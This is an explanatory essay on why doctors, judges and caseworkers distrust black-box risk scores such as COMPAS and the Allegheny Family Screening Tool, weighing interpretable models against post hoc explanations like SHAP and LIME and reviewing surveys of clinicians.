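# Why experts in medicine, criminal justice and social services distrust black-box predictions, and what interpretable models offer them

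## What black-box and interpretable models are

An interpretable model is a predictive model simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from the facts of a case to a prediction. A black-box model is one whose workings the user cannot follow. The distinction matters most when a professional has to act on the prediction and answer for the result, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, a judge ruling on release, or a child-welfare worker deciding whether to send an investigator to a family's home.

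A predictive model, whether black-box or interpretable, is a formula or procedure that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, usually the chance of an event. Statisticians fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, keep the version with the smallest errors, and then apply it to new cases. If the event is bad, people call the estimate a risk score. The practice is older than computers. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) traces research on the statistical prediction of reoffending back almost a hundred years.

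### How a score reaches the person who decides

Some medical risk scores are short point systems that a doctor can add up by hand. Physicians have developed hundreds of these, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a much-cited critique of black boxes by a computer scientist at Duke University. Other scores come from software that analyzes the patient's electronic record or an X-ray and displays a number or a warning, and the doctor may be unable to see what went into it. The doctor decides on the treatment in both cases.

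In American criminal justice, risk scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing, probation and parole. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner and colleagues, 2020) reports that some states use open formulas that anyone can check, while others buy commercial tools. The most disputed of these is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) describes how that state uses it. A probation agent fills in COMPAS while interviewing the defendant for the presentence report, which the judge reads before passing sentence. The software rates the defendant's chance of a new felony arrest within three years as low, medium or high, with separate ratings for violent and non-violent felonies. It also rates "needs" such as substance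 abuse or unstable housing. Michigan's agents use the results to plan supervision, not to recommend prison or probation, and the judge decides the sentence.

The best-documented example in child welfare is the Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse, a call screener enters the details and generates a score. The first version drew on more than 100 factors from linked records, such as jail bookings and publicly funded mental health services, and scored each child from 1 to 20, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The screener sees only the highest score among the children on the report and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides whether to investigate. The software flags some scores as "mandatory" investigations, but supervisors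 can override the flag, and between 2016 and 2018 they sent investigators in only 61% of these cases.

A model can only predict outcomes that someone has recorded. Allegheny County's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the tool's score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the first version predicted two administrative events: a child's removal from home after an investigation, and a new report after a decision not to investigate. COMPAS likewise predicts arrests rather than crimes.

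### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black-box model, though some models are both. The first is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are. An engineer can print out every number in a network's many layers of arithmetic, but nobody can hold the whole calculation in mind. The second is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see the formula, however short it is.

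Researchers can run test cases through a complicated but open model, and they know which variables it uses and the general form of the calculation. They may not have even that much information or access when a model is simple but secret. Secrecy also gives a company a reason to make its model more complicated, Rudin points out, because a competitor could easily work out a proprietary formula with very few terms.

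A model can be public and still be hard to follow. Allegheny County published its method, and the first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and uses a standard formula to turn the sum into a probability. But a screener cannot work through a hundred weights during a call, and the screen shows a single number beside a drawing of a thermometer.

### COMPAS: secret, but not very complicated

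COMPAS shows the reverse case. Its owner, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, keeps the exact calculation as a trade secret but has published its outline. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the score for violent reoffending is a sum of five weighted terms:

violent risk = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

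The last three terms are subscales that each combine several questionnaire answers. "Noncompliance", for example, includes failures under earlier supervision. The company does not disclose the weights. The software compares the weighted sum with those of a reference group of offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 usually means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The decile is a rank, not a probability, so an 8 does not mean an 80% risk.

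Even without knowing the weights, a reader of the formula can make sense of results that look odd. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man who is in the top decile for history of violence, was first arrested at 33 and has no record of noncompliance. His violent risk is only in decile 3 because the two age terms lower it so much. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be in decile 8.

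The number of inputs COMPAS uses to score risk is disputed, but it is much smaller than the 137 items on its questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker wrote in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that COMPAS rests on 137 variables, and figures of "130-odd" became common. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, objected to the same number in a different article. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that most of the 137 items measure needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and her co-authors accepted that the violent recidivism score uses at most 26 of the 137. Those 26 items make up three subscales, with nine items on violence, five on noncompliance and twelve on education and work. The company's count of six makes sense only if it treats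 a whole subscale as one input.

Outsiders cannot settle simple points of fact about a secret model. The formula in Northpointe's guide to COMPAS implies that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted scores against age for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost nothing else on their record. If the formula were right, these lowest scores would form a straight line. Instead, the lowest raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners and had left out "appropriate variable transformations". Neither the researchers nor a defendant could check the reconstruction against the real formula. Rudin nonetheless concludes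 from the documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the company published it.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers can give users reasons for a prediction in two ways. They can restrict the model from the start so that its own calculation serves as the reason. Or they can build whichever model predicts best, then use a separate method to generate a post hoc explanation of the result.

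Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the first approach in terms of what the fitting procedure tries to make small:

average error on past cases + C × penalty for being hard to understand

The penalty might be the number of variables in the model, and the constant C sets how much extra error the makers will accept for a simpler model. They can also impose hard limits, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as past offences increase. This approach produces scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, and rule lists, which are short chains of if-then statements.

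Post hoc explanations describe a black box's predictions without changing the model. Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each variable contributed to the prediction in one case. LIME does this by running the black box on many slightly altered copies of the case and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the variables, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Counterfactual explanations instead state a change that would have reversed the result, for example that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with $1,000 less debt.

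With all of these, the user has to ask about fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the black box computes. An explanation can reproduce the predictions well and still misdescribe the calculation. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race correlates with both in American data, a second model could imitate the first fairly accurately with a rule about race, and a defendant would then be told that the prediction was based on skin colour when it was not. Saliency maps have a different weakness, because they mark the part of the picture that mattered but don't show how the network used it. Rudin shows an image classifier's maps for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, and they look essentially alike.

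"Interpretable" has no single definition. Rudin and her co-authors hold that it depends on the domain. For tabular data, where each column means something on its own (age, number of past strokes), it usually includes sparsity, the use of few variables. Limiting a photograph classifier to six pixels wouldn't make it easier to understand, and it may help more to show which known examples the new image resembles. Interpretability also depends on the user, since a statistician can easily read a table of regression weights that would be almost useless to a caseworker who has never seen one. The whole model doesn't always have to be short. A lender might have hundreds of rules for refusing credit and still be able to show a rejected applicant the one rule that applied.

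### How to tell whether a model is accurate

Claims that one model is "more accurate" than another rest on a few measures, which a small invented example illustrates. A model estimated the risk that each of ten people would be rearrested within two years of leaving jail, and the two years are now over.

| Person | Predicted risk | Rearrested? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | no |
| B | 70% | yes |
| C | 60% | yes |
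| D | 50% | no |
| E | 40% | yes |
| F | 35% | no |
| G | 25% | yes |
| H | 20% | no |
| I | 15% | no |
| J | 5% | no |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event happened, here four in ten, or 40%.

*AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Pairing each person who was rearrested with each person who was not gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. In 17 of them, the rearrested person had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

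*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome actually occurs. The five people at the top of the table have an average predicted risk of 60%, and three of them were rearrested. The bottom five have an average of 20%, and one was rearrested, so this model is well calibrated. Halving every predicted risk would leave the order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model would understate everyone's risk by half.

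*Precision among the top-ranked cases* suits an agency that can act on only a few. If it has the staff to supervise three people closely and picks A, B and C, its precision is 67%, because two of the three were later rearrested.

Real tools perform about as well as the invented one. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services reported an AUC of 0.71 for the COMPAS reoffending scale among people on probation, with rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low-risk group, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high. Expected and actual rates agreed closely, which is evidence of calibration. Allegheny County reported an AUC of 0.70 for the first version of its tool, after correcting a higher figure caused by an error in how the developers had split their data. The county described this as "70 percent" accuracy, which is easy to misread because an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of predictions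 are right.

AUC also depends on who is in the sample. If ten obviously safe people were added to the table, each with a predicted risk of 1%, and none were rearrested, the AUC would rise from 0.71 to 0.89, although the model would sort the original ten no better than before. Rudin, Chen and colleagues cite an example from fertility medicine, where many obvious cases had inflated the AUC reported for a black box.

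A low base rate can also make most of a tool's flags wrong. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will have the outcome and 30% of those who will not. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 40%, it flags 280 correctly and 180 wrongly, so most flags are right. If only 2% will have the outcome, the same tool flags 14 people correctly and 294 wrongly. Many of the events that doctors and caseworkers fear most are this rare.

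### What the evidence has to answer

All of these measures evaluate the model alone, before anyone acts on its score. A supervisor may disregard an accurate score, and a judge may follow an inaccurate one, an error researchers call over-reliance. The case for interpretable models therefore raises three questions that need different evidence. Surveys and interviews can establish what experts want from a score, but not whether giving them reasons helps. Theory and comparisons on the same data can address whether interpretable models predict less accurately. Only observing people make decisions, in experiments or at work, can show whether they decide better with these models. An interpretable model might match a black box on AUC and change no decisions, while a slightly less accurate one might do more good if its users could see when it was wrong.

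## The argument that experts need to see the reasons, and the objections to it

The best-known case for interpretable models is Rudin's. She starts from the fact that a person, not the model, makes the decision. A judge or doctor has to combine the score with facts the model lacks, notice when the score is wrong, answer for the result, and explain it to the people it affects. Rudin argues that a black box makes these tasks harder and that post hoc explanations don't solve the problem. She also makes a separate, empirical claim that an interpretable model usually predicts just as accurately.

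A list of the model's inputs, together with good evidence of how well it predicts, might meet each of these needs more simply than an interpretable model would.

### What an expert has to do with a score

COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. The judge is supposed to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects a brutal assault will give the assault too little weight. A list of inputs would correct that misunderstanding, but the judge still wouldn't know how much to adjust the estimate.

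Seeing the weights helps a little more. In a five-line scoring system for rearrest that Rudin reprints, a person with 0 points has a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years of release, and a person with 1 point has a 50% risk. Being aged 18 to 24 at release earns one point, so a judge can ask whether the current charge, which the model leaves out, matters about as much as being young. The judge still has to guess, because the model has no weight for the charge.

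Catching errors is a different task, and what it requires depends on who is looking. A defendant who has had two arrests but sees "7 prior arrests" on the sheet can object without knowing the formula, although he needs it to show that the mistake changed his score. Flaws in the model itself are harder to spot. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and not the condition of the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. This partly supports the objectors, since a rough explanation may be enough for the people who build and test a model. They can also test the model at another hospital, where it is likely to lose accuracy if it relies on local equipment.

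*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists among the ethical worries about black boxes a "reconciliation problem", in which a clinician who disagrees with the model has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient can safely go home, but the software rates him high risk. If she knows that 60% of patients with this rating get worse, she has a good reason to take it seriously and a good defence if she follows it. But she can't tell from that figure whether this patient is among the other 40%. Validation can justify following the score as a general policy, but to justify departing from it in one case, she needs to know something about that case. With a readable model, she might find that the rating rests on a blood test taken before treatment began, and discount it.

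Answering for the decision also raises the question of who bears the consequences of mistakes. Rudin points out that an error in a score can keep someone in prison for extra years, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Interpretability would make the error easier to prove, though the company's liability would still depend on contracts and courts.

Reporting a tool's overall performance is least useful for giving reasons to the person affected. Rudin, Wang and Coker treat transparency as a form of procedural fairness. They think it is unfair to make decisions about someone's life with an error-prone system without entitling them to a clear explanation they can check. Telling a defendant that the tool has an AUC of 0.7 doesn't help him dispute his own score. He needs the data entered about him and a public formula simple enough for him or his lawyer to work through.

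Patients may care less about seeing the reasons. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2025) argues that people need to understand a decision where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but might give up some understanding for better performance in much of medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that members of the public who debated the matter in citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than elsewhere. The demand for reasons is therefore strongest in courts and child welfare, where the state acts on people without their consent.

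One objection to publishing formulas is that people will game them. Rudin replies that this isn't a problem for a well-designed credit score, because people improve such a score by becoming more creditworthy. This argument works for debts and prior arrests, but less well for a questionnaire that asks a defendant about his friends, since he can adjust his answers once he knows which ones count against him.

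Rudin's proposal is milder than her paper's title. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. Under either rule, a hospital could still buy a black box that predicts better than the interpretable models.

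### The fidelity argument

A company can also keep its black box and attach an explanation to each prediction. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, she reasons, it would be the same function in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't know whether the explanation is correct can't trust it, and so can't trust the black box either.

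The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for one kind of explanation, a simple second model that approximates the whole of the original model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a similar result for random functions, where any explanation much simpler than the function must have substantial error. A risk model, by contrast, is fitted to regularities in the data, so how much of it a simple explanation can capture has to be measured case by case.

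An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. The lender can check the counterfactual about the loan applicant's $1,000 of debt by running the application again. But even if it is true, it is a single fact about the model and may leave out nearly everything else about it.

The 90% figure measures agreement between two outputs, and the user can see both. Suppose a simple stand-in agrees with the black box on 900 of 1,000 defendants. For the other 100, a clerk can see that one model's rating is "high" and the other's is "low", and can discard the explanation. The more serious problem is with the 900, where the outputs match but the reasons may not, as in Rudin's example of the explanation that wrongly cites race. She calls this the more important misconception. This argument is much better than the one about the 10%, because it applies however high the agreement is.

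Her last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, doesn't follow. A doctor who loses faith in an explanation loses one reason to trust the model, but she still has another if the model has predicted well for thousands of new patients. The fidelity argument does prove that matching the black box's predictions isn't enough to certify an explanation, so anyone who relies on one needs separate evidence that it describes the actual calculation. An interpretable model doesn't require this evidence because it has no separate explanation to check.

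### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a stand-in that uses the wrong variables is an analysis by ProPublica, an American investigative news organization. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County and matched them with court records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted whether COMPAS rated each person medium or high risk rather than low. The predictors were race, sex, three age bands, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The reporters concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

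The 45% comes from a coefficient of 0.477 for Black defendants, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by e^0.477, or 1.61. The model's reference case is a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, who has no prior offences and did not reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9%. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men had five prior offences, the chances would be 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man, so the Black man would be only about 26% more likely to get a medium or high score.

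The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, as ProPublica itself reported. ProPublica's regression could still give race a weight because ProPublica did not have the answers to the questions on work and education that feed the score, or to ten more on substance abuse. Wherever those answers correlate with race, the regression attributes their effect to race.

Age may do the same. ProPublica's reporters grouped ages into bands, so an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old count alike, although COMPAS scores seem to fall fastest with age among the young. Rudin, Wang and Coker criticize ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age, which is not quite right, but bands have a similar weakness. When Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. They couldn't verify that against the real formula either.

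None of this shows that COMPAS is fair. ProPublica's most quoted result is a count that needed no regression, so it holds whatever formula COMPAS uses. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Rudin, Wang and Coker respond by showing that a model based only on age is just as "unfair" by this measure. A formula without race can also include close substitutes for disadvantage. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks people how hard it is for them to find a job above the minimum wage.

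So the regression described reasonably well who gets high scores, though it poorly explained how the software computes them. But a county official who heard only that the formula leaves out race could easily draw a false conclusion about the results.

### What the theorems on feature attribution add

SHAP splits one prediction into contributions from each variable, instead of building a stand-in for the model as ProPublica's regression did. Mathematical work published since Rudin's paper has found limits to this approach too. A small invented example shows the kind of difficulty involved.

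Suppose a tool flags anyone who has a prior arrest or is under 25. Half the population has a prior arrest, half is under 25, and the two are unrelated, so the tool flags 75% of people. It flags a man of 40 with a prior arrest. His arrest guarantees the flag by itself, and no change in his age could remove it. SHAP averages over the order in which the facts become known:

- If the arrest comes first, the expected chance of a flag goes from 75% to 100%, and his age then adds nothing.
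- If his age comes first, the chance drops from 75% to 50%, and the arrest then lifts it to 100%.

On average, the arrest gets +37.5 points and his age gets −12.5. His age made no difference to whether he was flagged, but he would naturally read the negative score as meaning that it counted in his favour.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that worse cases exist, in which Shapley values rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one or give a relevant variable exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. How common such cases are in real risk scores is an open question.

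Experts often want to know what would happen if one fact were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP can do no better than random guessing at answering this. This is because a patient's SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the model's prediction for her and its average prediction, so they depend on how the model treats people quite unlike her. Two models can give her identical SHAP values even if a rise in her blood pressure would raise one model's prediction and lower the other's. The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets.

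Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. The expert needs access to the model to do this, but the model doesn't have to be simple. A hospital can usually arrange access, but a defendant facing a secret formula can't.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, come closest to proving what Rudin believes. They call an explanation informative if it rules out patterns of prediction that the prediction alone does not. SHAP values are uninformative for a decision tree that may be of any size, and a counterfactual explanation is uninformative for a smooth function that may bend arbitrarily sharply. Both become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow or that the function changes slowly. An explanation of a single case is thus reliable mainly for models that are already fairly simple. The result also suggests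 a compromise in which the maker of a complex model publishes a guaranteed limit on how quickly its predictions can change.

A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) applies to interpretable models too. It concerns variables that carry nearly the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio often do. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next a model that relies on the debt ratio, with equally good predictions. A ranking of the variables by importance can then stay the same across runs only if it reports a tie or is wrong about some of the models. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. An auditor who uses SHAP to find out whether a model relies on a substitute for race could get different answers from two training runs on the same data.

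A model limited to a few variables has a related problem, because it may include one of the pair and leave out the other more or less by accident. The resulting explanation is true of that model, but an equally good model might have a different one.

### What post hoc explanations might still be good for

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but defend them anyway. They argue that human experts often give reasons that don't match what went on in their heads, and that other people rely on those reasons all the time. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are strictly false. If an approximate explanation lets a doctor predict how the output would change with the input, she understands something useful about the system. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists did better with highlighted images. More experiments of that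 kind are needed to settle the question.

The comparison with human experts is fair up to a point, but a doctor can question a colleague, give her a new fact and see whether she changes her mind. Hatherley and his co-authors supply the best counterexample themselves, in a footnote about a manager who rejects a project "for lack of budget" when he really fears for his own position. The stated reason may be a good one, but finding the money won't change his decision. Similarly, a rejected borrower who is given a false explanation may pay off a debt without changing the lender's decision.

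### The charge of lethal prejudice

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the demand for reasons is misplaced in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain, but they had evidence that both drugs helped patients. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory of how breast cancer spreads, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes, in a line that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote, that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

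London also reinterprets an example his opponents often cite. A neural network trained on pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die, which was true because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics treat this as a hidden flaw that only a readable model would reveal. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients under standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. He proposes approving each tool for one stated purpose and testing it for that purpose. But somebody has to notice the asthma pattern before asking whether it suits the purpose, and people notice such patterns more easily in a model they can read.

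The aspirin comparison is weaker than it seems, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while a high AUC shows only that a model predicts well. It doesn't show whether patients fare better when doctors use the model. London accepts this and asks for trials that measure outcomes, so his argument supports only those opaque tools that have passed such trials. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard found little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefit patients.

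Their own reply is that a preference for accuracy can be lethal too, because patients gain nothing from a more accurate black box if doctors refuse to use it. On this argument, designers have reason to build what doctors will use, even if the doctors' preference is itself a prejudice. Nor is accuracy every clinician's priority. One pathologist wanted software only to point out suspicious areas and said that "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

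That last step is weak, since a hospital could try to change the prejudice before giving up accuracy to accommodate it. Their stronger point is that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health for patients, because a prediction's effect depends on how the doctor reacts to it. Interpretability doesn't guarantee better health either, for the same reason. The authors claim only that a less accurate but interpretable system "may" produce better results in some cases, and neither they nor London can say how often.

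It is also unclear how much accuracy developers lose by using interpretable models. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) describes interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose. The restriction reduces accuracy only if no model with close to the best accuracy meets it. Even then, developers measure the loss against recorded outcomes such as arrests, which may be a poor substitute for what people care about.

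### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agreed with Rudin that post hoc explanations of individual predictions are unreliable. But they recommended thorough validation instead of simpler models, using data from the developer's own setting and from elsewhere, as a more direct route to safety and trust.

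Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, describes what such evidence might contain. Kelly distinguishes trust based on following a model's reasoning from trust based on its record, and argues that hospitals should use the record to decide whether to deploy it. The supplier would promise that the model's stated risks match observed frequencies, that they also match within each relevant group of patients, and that the model signals greater uncertainty when a case is unlike its training data. Each promise would come with a test, and a breach would trigger a review or suspension.

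The promise about uncertainty partly meets the needs of the doctor at the bedside, because it warns her about particular patients. But it wouldn't catch a data-entry error. If a clerk types 7 prior arrests instead of 2, the case looks ordinary, and the model may return a confident but badly wrong score.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think that neither explaining each prediction nor citing overall accuracy gives clinicians what they need. They propose "institutional explanations", from which users learn who designed the system, what choices the designers made and how they tried to avoid bias. People already trust laboratories and drug regulators on the basis of roughly this kind of information. These explanations are a sensible basis for a hospital's decision to buy a system, but they give a defendant no way to contest his own score.

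### Experts also rejected formulas they could read

Experts resisted formulas long before complicated software existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In a study published in 1965, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the results of a personality test, and they were right between 55% and 67% of the time. A formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly ahead in only a small minority.

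A clinician could work out Goldberg's formula by hand. Yet Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that this research had had little effect on everyday practice. Their findings suggest that experts may instead distrust scores because they object to a formula taking over part of their judgement, and would object whether or not they could read it.

Meehl also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, just as Rudin's judge should add the facts that COMPAS lacks. But experts make too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula introduce more errors than they correct. Showing them the model's reasons might help them choose the right exceptions, but it might equally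 give them more grounds for making wrong ones.

Some of the old resistance may have been justified. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole formula that added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The formula was completely readable, so a reader could see what was wrong with it.

Later research supports both accounts. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarize work on "algorithm aversion", the habit of rejecting an algorithm's recommendations even when following them would give better results. It is most common among people with expertise in the field and those who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, which fits Meehl's account. It is also more common when users find the algorithm opaque, which fits Rudin's argument. If opacity is the main cause, experts should accept a readable score that they would have refused as a black box, but they will often still refuse it if Meehl's account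 is nearer the truth.

Sometimes the distrust comes from doubts about an institution's aims, not from the formula or the expert's pride. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge recalls how the British government used an algorithm to set school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It marked down thousands of pupils, particularly at state schools in poor areas. The published formula gave most weight to each school's past results because officials wanted to prevent grade inflation, which they had not said beforehand. A clearer formula could not have reconciled that aim with fairness to individual pupils. Coyle expects the same difficulty in policing and welfare, where many people doubt that the agency has their interests at heart. She thinks governments should make those institutions trustworthy before asking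 people to trust their algorithms.

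## What clinicians, judges and caseworkers say in surveys and interviews

When researchers ask, most doctors say they distrust scores mainly because they can't see the reasons behind them. But doctors, judges and caseworkers also give other reasons for distrust that a readable formula wouldn't address, and many of them ignore scores that are already simple.

### Doctors

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a computer program that advised them on diagnosis and treatment. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford University, and the other 61 worked at its medical school or in practices affiliated with it. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

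Physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its advice. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came fourteenth, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. The ratings don't quite support this, because physicians may have rated "never" as unimportant knowing that their colleagues make mistakes too, and they weren't asked how many extra errors they would accept in exchange for an explanation.

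On average, the same physicians doubted that such programs would reduce the need for specialists, threaten their self-image or diminish their judgement. This is evidence against professional pride being the main obstacle, but more than half of the sample had chosen to attend a course on the subject, so they may have been more receptive than most physicians.

Almost four decades later, for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The researchers described hypothetical cases, such as an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor had suspected nothing, and asked the clinicians what they would want to know. The clinicians wanted to see which variables had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their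 decision to patients and colleagues. One emergency doctor said that if the model departed from the usual protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". The clinicians would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short.

The clinicians would keep using a tool, however, if its predictions had repeatedly come true for their own patients. They wanted evidence that the tool was accurate rather than reasons for its predictions, but personal experience is a poor source of that evidence. A doctor who sees only a few cardiac arrests a year can't tell from those cases whether a model is well calibrated.

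Newer surveys have found the same demand for reasons. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each variable contributed. Knowing how uncertain the model was drew the most "strongly agree" answers, though ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Participants cared less about the mathematics behind the model.

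Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Understanding an AI system's output increases their trust in it, 79% agreed, and the same share thought that relying on AI too much endangers patients. While 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, only 44% would for a critically ill one. Opacity alone can't explain that drop, since an opaque system is equally opaque for both patients, although doctors may feel the lack of an explanation more when a life is at risk.

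### Questions about data and blame

Other clinicians ask what data a model was trained on before they ask how it works. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to know the origin and size of the training data and which patients the developers had excluded, so they could judge whether their own patient belonged to the same population. They also wanted performance measures that relate more closely to their decisions than AUC does, and specific warnings about when not to use the model.

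Mingels illustrates the need for such warnings with INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished curative treatment. When people used it to choose a first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. A doctor who could read every term of a formula could still make that mistake if nobody had told her which patients it was for.

*Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian hospital laboratories that test the function of nerves, muscles and the brain. Of these, 61% said they would trust AI more if it were trained on Norwegian data, 34% if it were trained on European data, and 6% if it were trained on data from elsewhere. Their most common concerns were who is responsible when something goes wrong (70%) and losing the ability to make a diagnosis without AI (63%).

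The survey's list of possible concerns had no item about being unable to see how the system reaches its conclusions, so the percentages can't show whether these staff worry more about blame than about hidden reasoning. Respondents did raise hidden reasoning in their free comments.

Doctors' concern about blame also affects what they want from an explanation. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, some of whom were uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the AI. For them, an explanation would have to create trust and also give them something they could say in their own defence.

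### How doctors react to models they can read

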